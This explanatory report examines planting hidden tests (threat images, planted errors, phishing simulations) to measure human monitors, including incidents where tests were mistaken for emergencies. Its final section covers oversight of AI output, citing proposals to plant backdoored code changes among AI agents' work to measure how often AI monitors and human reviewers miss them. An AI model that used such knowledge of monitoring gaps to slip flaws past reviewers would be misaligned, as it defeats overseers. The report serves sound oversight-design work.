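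Real material is harder to recognise than imitations, as Houston found with its drug samples. Hundl and colleagues don't report the share of tests that analysts spotted each year, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The supply of real material is also limited. Neuman and colleagues say the guns awaiting destruction vary too little in type and quality. In document or software review, the equivalent of real material would be a real mistake that a colleague later caught, given to a reviewer who has never seen it.

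Tests should be timed randomly, so that operators can never rule out that an item is a test. If every page of ten questions contains exactly one test, a worker who has found it can neglect the other nine. If each question instead has an independent 10 percent chance of being a test, a worker who finds one learns nothing about the rest. About 35 percent of pages will then contain no test, and some will contain several. None of these studies compared random with regular tests, so the case for random timing rests on this reasoning.

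Employers can look for gaming by comparing how workers treat test ("gold") questions and ordinary ones. A worker who spends far less time on the ordinary questions may have learned to tell the two apart. Checco and colleagues warn that this comparison can also flag honest workers who work fast or take extra care when they recognise a test, so a flag is a reason to investigate and not proof of cheating.

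Independent covert tests provide a check because they use real objects, which have none of the flaws of inserted images. If scores on test images rise for years while covert test results stay the same, the airport should suspect that screeners are improving only on the test images. Covert tests can leak too, as the TSA's local tests apparently did.

Independence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)*, a proposal for checking cannabis laboratories, considers having state agents buy products in shops and test whether the labels are accurate. If the results don't match the label, either laboratory could be wrong. In Houston, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a test sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

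## Effects on workload, trust in the automation and staff morale

Monitors treat a well-disguised test event as a real target until they learn it was a test. They spend time on it and may draw conclusions from it about the machine they supervise. Afterwards they know that their employer deceived them, and some mind this more than others.

### Fake targets and fake machine failures

A screener could find hundreds of fake guns in X-ray images without any reason to trust the X-ray machine less, because each gun seems to belong to a passenger. But a wrong figure planted in a software-written summary looks like the software's mistake. Suppose the software gets 99 percent of its summaries right and the employer plants errors in 2 percent of them. A reviewer who catches every error and can't tell planted ones from real ones will see the software fail about 3 percent of the time, three times its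 true rate.

Some airport tests have the same effect. When a hold-baggage scanner's software inserts a stored image of a harmless bag along with its false alarm, the scanner appears to raise more false alarms than it really does.

Disclosure lets people correct for this, since a reviewer who knows which errors were planted can leave them out when judging the software. The experiments below can't show whether people actually do so, because the participants had no reason to think that anyone had staged the failures.

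### How people respond when an aid fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students in Berlin supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the cause and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it.

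During training, one group worked with an aid that caught all ten faults. For the other group, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Trained with a perfect aid | Trained with an aid that missed two faults |
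|---|---|---|
| Look-ups of system data per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

Most of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail overlooked the first fault it missed, so the warning alone evidently did little. They then seem to have learned about as much from that one failure during the work as the other students had learned from two in training.

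Missed alarms did not make students more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, the aid instead gave some trainees wrong diagnoses. These trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but they did not look up more data while the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function that had failed, but not about the other function.

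This looks more like better-placed trust than general distrust, though Bahner and colleagues mention older work in which distrust did spread from one function to another. It also means an employer has to plant every kind of error that reviewers should look for, as the research on rare targets and incentives also suggests. The trust is well placed only if the machine fails in the ways the tests imitate. If the software never makes arithmetic errors, planting them would make reviewers check its sums, perhaps at the expense of catching its actual mistakes.

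In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) inserted the failure during use. They gave 88 students a similar task, and for half of them the aid got its first diagnosis of the session wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. About 5 percent of the students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent of the others.

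In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked up 97 percent of the data they needed to verify each diagnosis, and the others looked up 92 percent. This difference lasted the whole session. Trust, however, dropped sharply after the failure and then recovered slowly as the aid kept getting things right, although it never reached the other group's level. Trust ratings therefore do not reliably show how carefully people check.

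An employer also can't tell how carefully reviewers check just by recording whether they opened the evidence. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had looked at all the data that contradicted it, but four of them seemed to have paid little attention to it.

Neither experiment measured how often people rejected correct advice, so people who caught more of the wrong advice could also have rejected more of the correct advice. Both experiments were also too short to show what happens over months. The two students who followed the wrong advice despite the early failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses in between, but two people are too few to show that the protection weakened over time.

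### Repeated failures

An employer who uses planted errors will insert many of them. Reichenbach and colleagues found that a second failure reduced trust less than the first, and *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research that found the same pattern with robots. It also suggests that people adapt more easily when a robot repeats one type of failure than when its failures vary. Test designers who vary the planted errors can therefore cover more of what can go wrong, but they may reduce trust in the machine more.

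Trust can recover even while a machine keeps making errors. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) studied robots that physically assist people, including a bathing robot that made intentional errors. Participants' ratings of this robot's reliability and technical competence fell at first, then returned almost to their starting level despite further mistakes. The researchers could not explain the recovery, but suggested that people may have seen these errors as less severe than those of a feeding robot in the same study.

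*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect machines to be perfect and give each error too much weight. Planted errors could make people underestimate it further. The paper also cites research in which aids that were right less than about 70 to 75 percent of the time could leave people worse off than no aid. Planted errors don't make the aid itself less accurate, but a reviewer who believed it was that bad might ignore good advice. An employer is unlikely to create this impression by accident, because an aid that is right 95 percent of the time would need planted errors in more than a fifth of its output to appear less than 75 percent reliable.

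### The cost in time and effort

Few studies have measured how much workload test events add. The Berlin students whose aid had missed alarms in training made about one extra look-up every 13 seconds. Reichenbach's students checked more of the data after an early failure but did not take measurably longer. Some of the experiments on sonar displays and rare targets found slower decisions or more false alarms. No published study appears to have compared screeners' ratings of effort with and without threat image projection (TIP), a gap that matters because monitoring is already tiring.

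An employer can estimate the cost in staff time with a simple sum:

extra minutes = tests × minutes per test + harmless items × extra minutes per item + extra false alarms × minutes per false alarm

Suppose an airport screens 10,000 bags a day and puts tests into 2 percent of them. Each test takes ten seconds, including the message and the second look at the bag. Screeners also spend half a second longer on each of the remaining bags, and their false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 6 percent. Each false alarm leads to a hand search that takes three minutes of staff time.

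| Source of extra work | Calculation | Staff minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Test events | 200 × 10 seconds | 33 |
| Slower decisions on other bags | 9,800 × 0.5 seconds | 82 |
| Searches after extra false alarms | 98 × 3 minutes | 294 |
| Total | | 409 |

The airport needs almost seven more staff hours a day, of which the test events account for only about half an hour. The tests take little time because the software reveals the fake before anyone opens the bag. The extra false alarms take more staff time than the tests once the false-alarm rate rises by just over a tenth of a percentage point. If staff could resolve a false alarm by looking at the image again for 15 seconds, the 98 extra alarms would take about 25 minutes instead of nearly five hours. An airport that wants to reduce the staff time spent on testing should therefore look at how staff resolve false alarms before it looks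 at the number of tests.

Planted errors can add more work in document and code review, where someone has to invent each one and make sure it is removed afterwards, and the reviewer may spend half an hour explaining what is wrong with it.

### Whether screeners see TIP as help or surveillance

QinetiQ, which supplies the UK's threat images, lists greater motivation and vigilance among the benefits of TIP. Independent evidence of what screeners think is hard to find. Cormier and Fobes planned to survey both screeners and supervisors on TIP's usability, but the answers and the trial's other results do not appear to be public.

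Records of screeners' test results can be used to help them or to monitor them, depending on who sees the records and what follows. X-ray machines from Rapiscan Systems can show screeners a report on their own session after they log off, with their results for the month so far. Managers can also compare screeners by bags processed, hits, misses, and alarms on bags without a test. A private report of a missed test bomb is useful to the screener who missed it, but a ranking based on a few dozen tests mostly reflects luck, and screeners near the bottom would have good reason to resent it.

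### Reactions to simulated phishing

There is more research on how office workers feel about simulated phishing emails, which trick people in much the same way. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) cites several studies that raise concerns about employees' morale and well-being. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues explain in *Simulated Stress* that this could defeat the purpose of the tests, which is to help people learn, because stress and a loss of confidence in their own ability can make people learn less.

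CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says researchers had not directly tested some of the criticisms of simulated phishing. Critics say it undermines trust and creates a hostile environment in which employers blame staff for slips. Staff who fear blame may also stop reporting suspicious emails. CREST adds that the effects could depend on whether employers use the results for feedback, training or punishment.

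Many employees may not mind the tests. KnowBe4's *Breaking the Stigma* describes a survey by a company that sells them, in which 90 percent of employees agreed that the simulations improved their security awareness. KnowBe4 has an interest in that answer, and a person can find a test useful and still dislike it. But even KnowBe4 accepts that emails meant to provoke an emotional reaction, such as those promising a raise, contribute to the tests' bad reputation.

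A Canadian health board outraged its staff by sending them a phishing test that offered paid leave, ITPro reports. A security specialist warned that exercises that leave people feeling misled or embarrassed can undermine the behaviour they are meant to encourage. Yet attackers use such offers because they work, as the email about the vacation policy did at UC San Diego Health. The most realistic tests can also be the cruellest, especially when they promise overworked people time off that they won't get.

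A fake bomb in a suitcase doesn't have this problem. It promises the screener nothing, and finding it is the screener's job.

### Flawed patches sent to Linux reviewers

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested Linux kernel reviewers without their consent. They submitted deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to the kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. They used false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. They called the patches "hypocrite commits" because each looked helpful but would introduce a flaw. A paper about the patches followed in February 2021.

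The conflict peaked two months later over other patches. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* traces these to a separate project meant to find bugs automatically. The university's side said they came from a new analysis tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, objected that they were clearly incorrect and had arrived without warning, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*. He asked the other developers to stop accepting patches from anyone at the university and started a new review of those already accepted, according to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*.

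The University of Minnesota had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. If each took 15 minutes to review again, that alone would have taken about 100 hours. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* mentions complaints that the researchers had wasted developers' time and possibly endangered the kernel's security, with little or no outside oversight.

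According to *A statement on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021), the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board soon said that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to have been submitted in good faith. The board's full report of May 5 found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel. This doesn't prove that reviewers spotted every flaw, since a patch can be left out for other reasons.

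The researchers apologised in an open letter. On May 9 the University of Minnesota apologised again, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), for the extra work caused by an "inappropriately designed" project. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* summarises the Linux Technical Advisory Board's recommendations, which included an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practices that the board would write with researchers.

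The experiment did most of its damage by casting doubt on hundreds of ordinary contributions that were probably honest, even though only a handful were tests. Once reviewers knew that some people at the university had lied to them, they could no longer assume that a bad patch from there was an ordinary mistake. Something similar could happen inside a company if reviewers discovered that a colleague had been secretly submitting planted errors as their own work. Houston's crime laboratory avoids this by having a separate division run its tests, and the analysts know that this is the division's role.

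### Agreeing to tests without knowing when they come

The case for deception is that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested, as the forensic laboratories did in the 1977 study. Reviewers who knew which week to expect a flawed patch would presumably read more carefully that week, but a real attacker wouldn't warn them.

Critics reply that secret tests harm the people being tested. In its advice on phishing tests, CREST warns that staff who don't know about a programme feel under surveillance and come to see the security team as the enemy. The security team needs those staff to report real attacks. Secret tests also take people's time without asking them, which matters more when they are volunteers.

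Only the timing of each test has to be secret. An employer can tell staff that tests exist, what kinds to expect, who will see the results and what will happen to someone who misses one. Tests can still work under such an agreement, as they did with the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues and with Chen and Howe's volunteers. The FAA's plan for testing TIP included an informed-consent form.

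Knowing that tests exist may make people more careful with everything they check, which is what an employer who wants alert monitors is aiming for. This is a problem only for someone who wants to know how well people perform without tests, and the results still accurately measure their performance for as long as the programme continues.

General agreement to hidden tests has limits. An employee who could lose their job by refusing has not freely agreed, so the employer should at least negotiate the rules with staff or their representatives. Agreeing to be tested also doesn't mean agreeing to false results, such as the exaggerated miss rates in the experiment by Kunar and colleagues. Staff may accept fake invoices in their inbox but object to fake offers of leave, which an employer can keep out of live tests and show in open training instead.

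The Minnesota researchers could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission and recruited reviewers who were willing to receive a flawed patch at some point during the following year, without knowing which patch it was. Someone with authority over the code could have kept a list of the flaws and blocked any that a reviewer approved. That safeguard is necessary even if every reviewer consents, because the people who run Linux have not consented.

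## When tests are mistaken for emergencies and emergencies for tests

A monitor who has agreed to hidden tests can't know whether a danger they find is real or a test. Suppose one bag in 100 is shown with a test image of a bomb, and one in a million contains a real bomb. A million bags would then include, on average, 10,000 fake bombs and one real one. If both are equally easy to see, about one in 10,000 of the bombs a monitor sees is real.

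A screener who assumed that every bomb was a test would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000 and would let the real one through. Screeners therefore have to respond to tests and real bombs in the same way at first, by reporting the threat and holding the bag. That response also has to take little time. If reporting a bomb and waiting for the message takes ten seconds, the fakes take up about 28 hours of staff time for each real bomb. If staff closed the airport for two hours each time, the closures would add up to more than two years.

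Expensive measures have to wait until the software has had time to show a message identifying a test. If no message appears, either the bomb is real or the software has failed, and the likelihood of each depends on how often the software fails.

| Share of tests the software fails to disclose | Undisclosed fakes in 100 million bags | Real bombs | Chance that an undisclosed bomb is real |
|---|---|---|---|
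| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

Harmless objects that look like bombs would lower all the percentages in the last column. Still, few airport managers would keep a checkpoint open if there were a 9 percent chance of a bomb, or even a 1 percent chance.

### The test image that closed Atlanta's airport

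On 19 April 2006 a screener at Hartsfield-Jackson airport in Atlanta saw what looked like an explosive on her X-ray monitor. She pressed the button that should have shown whether the image was a test, but it did not respond, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. She called her supervisor, and staff opened the bags by hand. They found no bomb. According to Tom's Hardware's *Software glitch caused shutdown of Atlanta Hartsfield airport*, this added to their alarm, presumably because the bag could already have left the belt.

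Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours. No planes departed for more than an hour, arrivals ran at least 90 minutes late, and the disruption affected at least 120 flights. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) describes the result as an evacuation of the entire airport.

Kip Hawley, who ran the TSA, said he was pleased with the screeners, and they had done what the procedure required. But they had no second way to find out whether the image was a test. Staff identified it only in an overnight audit of the whole image library, according to a news report reposted by Strazzere (2010). A list of inserted images that a supervisor could open at once might have shown within minutes that it was a test, unless the same fault had also kept the image off the list.

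### Simulated missiles on NORAD's live displays

On 9 November 1979, the display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack, which was being used to test NORAD's new computers, had somehow reached the live display. This corrects newspaper accounts that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators had been unable to reproduce the exact fault after months of work, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

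*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains the official account, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's staff began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass attack, and the false data went automatically to other command centres. Within a minute, officers at those centres noticed something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. An emergency conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident of this. Ten fighters had taken off by mistake, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Smith's later Air Force article, *Test Control Flight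 keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, reports that the United States prepared its nuclear forces, but Brown wrote his account in the same month as the false alarm, and it is probably more reliable.

NORAD had two more false alerts in June 1980, this time caused by a routine test message. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's staff could not see what their own system was sending (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). Three days later NORAD tried to find the fault by running the live system in the same configuration. The error came back, and the crews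 started their engines again.

NORAD then replaced the line check with an ordinary communications message, which a wrong digit can't turn into a warning. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD also built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would have to test software on the live system.

### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a night-shift supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced missile drill. The supervisor chose the change of shift to make the drill harder and phoned the day shift pretending to be US Pacific Command (Alabama Public Radio, 2018). The recording that followed began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the phrase "this is not a drill" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Heavily redacted recording of missile alert drill is released*, 2018).

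Other officers in the room heard the word "exercise" and understood that it was a drill. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. He opened a menu that listed live and test alerts together and chose a live one. The software then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", according to the US communications regulator, the FCC. An officer will answer yes to that prompt whether he thinks missiles are coming or thinks he has picked a test. At 8:07 the agency told everyone in Hawaii to take shelter from an incoming missile.

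*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) lists further failures. The day supervisor had heard about the drill only minutes earlier, thought the night shift would carry it out, and was out of the room. Nobody else had to approve the alert. Only one officer thought the attack was real, so requiring a second approval would have stopped the alert. The agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. The agency announced the mistake on social media after 13 minutes but took 38 to send a correction to phones and broadcasters, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

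NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* notes that the officer refused to be interviewed by the FCC, so his written statement is the main evidence of what he heard. He had confused drills with real events before, according to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*. The agency fired him, but if a system lets one confused person alarm a whole state, someone else will eventually make the same mistake.

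### Test objects left behind in Manchester and Dublin

Unlike a fake bomb on a screen, a physical one has to be collected when the test ends. Sky Sports (2016) reports that a private company left a device behind at Old Trafford, Manchester United's stadium, after training search-dog handlers there on Wednesday 11 May 2016. Ground staff found it in a toilet the following Sunday, shortly before a match. According to The Independent's *Old Trafford 'bomb' scare*, it was a mobile phone taped to a gas pipe, and police called it "incredibly lifelike". Police evacuated the stadium, the match was called off, and army experts blew up the device. The42 estimates that refunds and free entry to the rearranged match could have cost the club more than €3.8 million.

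Manchester United said the company had signed the device off as recovered, according to BBC News' *Old Trafford evacuation*, so a check of the paperwork would have found nothing missing. The club added that dogs could not have found the device on match day because it contained no explosive. City AM's *Boss of security firm at heart of Old Trafford fake bomb gaffe* reports that the head of the company said there had been no need to evacuate. The police learned that the device was harmless only after they had blown it up.

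On 2 January 2010, Slovak police hid two samples of explosives in a passenger's luggage at Poprad-Tatry airport to train a sniffer dog. The dog's handler removed one sample, was called to another job and forgot the other, according to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*. The passenger, an electrician who knew nothing about the exercise, flew home to Dublin with 90 grams of RDX. Irish police heard about it days later. They sealed off his flat and evacuated the neighbours while an army team removed the explosive, RTÉ reported.

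Irish and Slovak officials gave different counts of the samples. Irish officials said the Slovaks had told them of nine, in the bags of nine passengers at two airports. Slovak officials spoke of two, both on one man's bag, according to HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane*.

### Real dangers taken for exercises

The Slovaks did send Dublin a warning about the real explosive, but their telex to the baggage company Servisair called it "not dangerous" and "only used for dog training", according to The Irish Times' *Slovak telex said no threat from explosive*. Servisair said it received hundreds of such messages a day and that nobody had told it of an emergency.

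Military staff have faced the same confusion during an attack. Some sailors at Pearl Harbor in 1941 took the first Japanese planes for an American exercise, and the Navy had to specify in its radio message about the raid that it was no drill. On 11 September 2001, an air traffic controller in Boston phoned the military's north-eastern air defence sector to report a hijacked aircraft and ask for fighters. NORAD was holding a large exercise at the time, and the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The controller replied that it was not an exercise or a test.

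The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found little harm in the confusion. NORAD's commander testified that it took about 30 seconds to adjust, and the Commission thought that the extra staff on duty for the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response. But staff could settle the question quickly because they could ask the person on the other end of the line, and a screener looking at an X-ray image can't do that. The answer also has to be believable. Hawaii's agency had used the words "this is not a drill" in a drill, and staff who get used to that can't rely on the phrase to identify a real attack.

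False alarms can also make people less ready to believe the next warning. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD's duty officers held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 about detections of possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack. After the 1979 alert, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote in a document published by the National Security Archive that "complacency" about such alarms disturbed him. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) warned that Hawaii's false alert had damaged the credibility of real ones, though she did not measure the damage.

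NORAD limited the risk of complacency by responding in stages. Every ambiguous detection led to a conference of duty officers, a few led to one with senior commanders, and none had led to the conference that includes the president. People could take each alarm seriously because the first stage required so little effort. Hart and Goldwater still doubted whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that arrived just after the false data, while everyone was looking for a computer fault.

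### Safeguards and what they cost in secrecy

Automatic disclosure barely reduces secrecy because it comes after the monitor's response. The Atlanta case shows that it needs a backup. A computer in the control room could keep its own list of every test, separate from the software that displays the message. If each system fails on one test in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both would miss only one test in a million. In the earlier example, that leaves one undisclosed fake for every 100 real bombs. Screeners should be able to request a check of the list only after reporting a threat, because otherwise they would ask about every suspicious bag.

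When people run the tests, somebody on duty has to know about each one. This makes the tests harder to keep secret, since everyone who knows can talk, and the TSA had trouble keeping its local covert tests secret. An employer can limit leaks by giving the list of tests to one duty officer outside the team being tested and recording each time the officer opens it. Each entry has to give the exact time, place and description of the object so that the officer can check whether an alarm matches. An officer who knows only that there are tests in the terminal that morning could dismiss a real bomb as one of them. Staff should still examine the bag after a match.

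Separate systems work well for testing equipment. The Air Force unit that Smith describes, founded after the 1979 alert, sets up isolated test networks about 150 times a year and keeps all participants on a conference call. By its own account, it has never had an incident. But a test of a person has to look like the real thing, so the separation must come after the person's decision. The Hawaii drill could have let the officer choose an alert and press the button while a block further down the line kept it from the public. (A planted error in a document needs a similar block, in case the reviewer approves it.) The block wouldn't give the test away if the officer couldn't see it. But if someone forgot to lift it, it would stop a real warning, so it should expire automatically after a few minutes.

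Visible marks are safer but reveal the test. NPSTC mentions alert software that labels its test mode with watermarks, colours and special numbering. These labels are fine for practising a procedure but useless for finding out whether someone notices a threat. Requiring a second person to approve a public alert doesn't reveal the test and takes only a little time, but it works only if that person checks the source of the warning and doesn't just trust the first person. Preparing a correction in advance, for release over the same channels as the alert, doesn't reveal the test either.

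Each agreed phrase must have only one meaning. The FCC recommended that emergency workers stop using the phrase "This is not a drill" in exercises, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). A drill that opens with "exercise" can test how well people follow a checklist but not whether they would believe a warning. People can also misuse the agreed phrases. Hawaii's agency released only fragments of its recording because someone could have copied the rest to fake an attack warning, the Star-Advertiser reports. An attacker could instead pass off a real attack as an exercise. Staff should confirm either kind of message by calling back on a known number or asking for a code that changes.

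Someone other than the person who placed the test objects should count them before and after the test. If a team hides ten objects a day and forgets one in 1,000, it will leave three or four behind each year. If a second person independently counts the returned objects and overlooks one missing object in 100, the team will lose one about every 27 years. The second person has to see the objects rather than rely on a signature, which proved worthless at Old Trafford. A serial number and a phone number inside the casing would help police identify a lost device without alerting the people searching for it. A bomber could copy the label, so it can't prove that a device is safe, but police can use the number to find a record that the bomber can't change. The Slovak Spectator (2010) reports that Slovakia went further and banned real explosive samples from travellers' luggage, which limits the harm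 when a count fails.

During a real incident, an employer should suspend the tests and account for any still in progress. NORAD's second alert in June 1980 came from experimenting on a live system that had caused a false alarm three days before. Once the tests are suspended, a bomb on the screen can't be a test image, so the control room can act on it at once. If the employer announced the suspension, screeners would know that something was wrong, perhaps before the police wanted it known, and they could learn to treat ordinary days as less serious. The employer can stop the tests without an announcement, because screeners should respond to a bomb in the same way whether tests are running or not.

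## How errors can be planted in human review of AI output

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's output, but approval doesn't prove that the person checked it. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. Either the algorithm was usually right or the officers had stopped questioning it. Planting known errors among the recommendations could have shown which, but those errors could also have left a victim without protection. Anyone who plants an error therefore has to keep it from taking effect.

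### The proposals and their aims

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, discusses the Spanish case in TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends "awareness checkpoints", short tasks that make the operator of an automated system pay attention again. A checkpoint can be a question about a scenario or a simulated anomaly, and the Supervisor gives TIP as an example. Checkpoints are mainly meant to keep operators alert, but the results also show how attentive they are. The Supervisor states that TIP prevents complacency. Its use in airports provides a working procedure to copy but does not prove that it improves detection.

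Gan and Gan are more concerned with whether reviewers would still have the skill to find errors if the automated checker they rely on broke down. They cite a study of doctors who began using AI to help find growths in the colon. The share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, although something other than lost skill may have caused the drop. Natural errors are often too rare to reveal such a loss, so Gan and Gan's test uses errors planted in verified cases.

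Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, focuses on AI companies whose agents do much of their research. People see very little of this work. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that companies plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that both the monitors and the people miss. For major decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a model, companies would also report how often staff override flawed proposals planted as tests. Outsiders have tested AI monitors this way, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published such a test of the people who review the monitors' flags.

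The combined miss rate would depend very little on how well the human reviewers perform. Suppose the monitors catch 95 percent of planted flaws, and people review a random one in 10,000 of the items the monitors passed. The combined miss rate is 5 percent if people miss every flaw in those items and 4.9995 percent if they find every one. To measure its human reviewers, a company has to send some planted flaws straight to them and report their miss rate on those flaws separately.

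Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* in June 2026, suggests that banks occasionally plant errors in AI output, track whether reviewers find them, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. The article also reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals. Automation bias was their most common answer for the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, named by 34 percent.

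In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a different test as an option in *Human review*. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI system, the tester supplies misleading information, presumably to see whether the reviewer will stand by a correct judgement.

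### One planted error in a loan file

Suppose an AI system reads a loan applicant's documents and writes a summary with a recommendation. A loan officer checks the summary against the documents and approves or corrects it. The applicant earns $6,000 a month and spends $2,400 of it, or 40 percent, on existing debts. The bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 36 percent of income.

The bank first has to choose which kinds of error to plant:

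| Kind of error | Planted version | Where the officer can find the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Income of $8,000 instead of $6,000 | Payslips |
| Missing fact | No mention of a second loan | Credit report |
| Wrong rule | A debt limit of 42 percent instead of 36 | Lending policy |
| Invented support | "Employer confirmed the job", with no confirmation on file | Correspondence |

Planted errors can be modelled on past mistakes, of which software companies have good records. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and traced each one to the code change that introduced it. Some were identified from reviewers' comments before the change was accepted, and others from later repairs. The bugs repaired later probably make better tests, because they had already got past any review. AI review agents missed more than 20 percent of the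 bugs people had found. They had more trouble with less severe bugs and with bugs that a reviewer can recognise only by looking at code elsewhere. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists the types of bug that studies report most often, chiefly functional and stability bugs, but the most common errors are not necessarily the ones reviewers miss.

Next, the bank needs a summary that someone has checked thoroughly. If it also contains a natural error, an officer who reports that error but overlooks the planted one has done something useful but scores a miss. Thorough checks can take a long time. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the hypothetical example of loan documents that take an AI system three minutes to prepare and a person 11 hours to verify. At that rate, 100 test files would take 1,100 hours to verify before any loan officer saw them. Closed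 files may take less work because staff have already been through them, and no applicant is waiting for a decision. The bank would have to change names and dates so that officers don't recognise the files.

The alteration can reveal that the case is a test or make the error too easy to find. If the editor raises the income to $8,000 but leaves the debt ratio at 40 percent, an officer can find the error with a calculator, without opening the payslips. If the editor also changes the ratio to 30 percent, the summary is consistent, the loan seems to meet the bank's limit, and only the payslips contradict it. A second person should confirm that the altered summary is wrong and that the officer has the documents to prove it.

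The file then joins an officer's ordinary queue at a random time. If the bank has software that compares summaries with payslips, the software may correct the income before the officer sees it. The bank can avoid this by running many altered files through the software in advance and using the ones it fails to correct. This is better than bypassing the software, which would test the officer on an error that would not normally get that far. Bugs planted in code need the same screening, because a bug caught by an automatic test never reaches the reviewer.

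An officer who misses the planted error approves a loan the applicant can't afford, so the approval must have no effect. The safest method is to follow TIP and alter only what the officer sees. The bank keeps the correct summary in its records, and approving the altered copy doesn't release any money. Similarly, a software company can show the reviewer a separate copy of the code, where approving a change doesn't add it to the product.

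Copies of a planted error can still spread if, for example, an officer emails the summary to a customer or another developer starts building on the flawed code. The hold can also fail. Suppose a bank plants 1,000 errors a year, officers miss 30 percent of them, and the hold fails one time in 200. One or two bad approvals will take effect each year. If a separate program checks every outgoing approval against the list of planted errors and misses one match in 100, the rate falls to about one bad approval every 67 years.

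Even the weaker hold might do more good than harm. If the bank handles 50,000 ordinary files a year and 1 percent contain a natural error, officers who catch one percentage point more of these errors will stop five more a year. But a customer will be angrier about an error the bank made on purpose.

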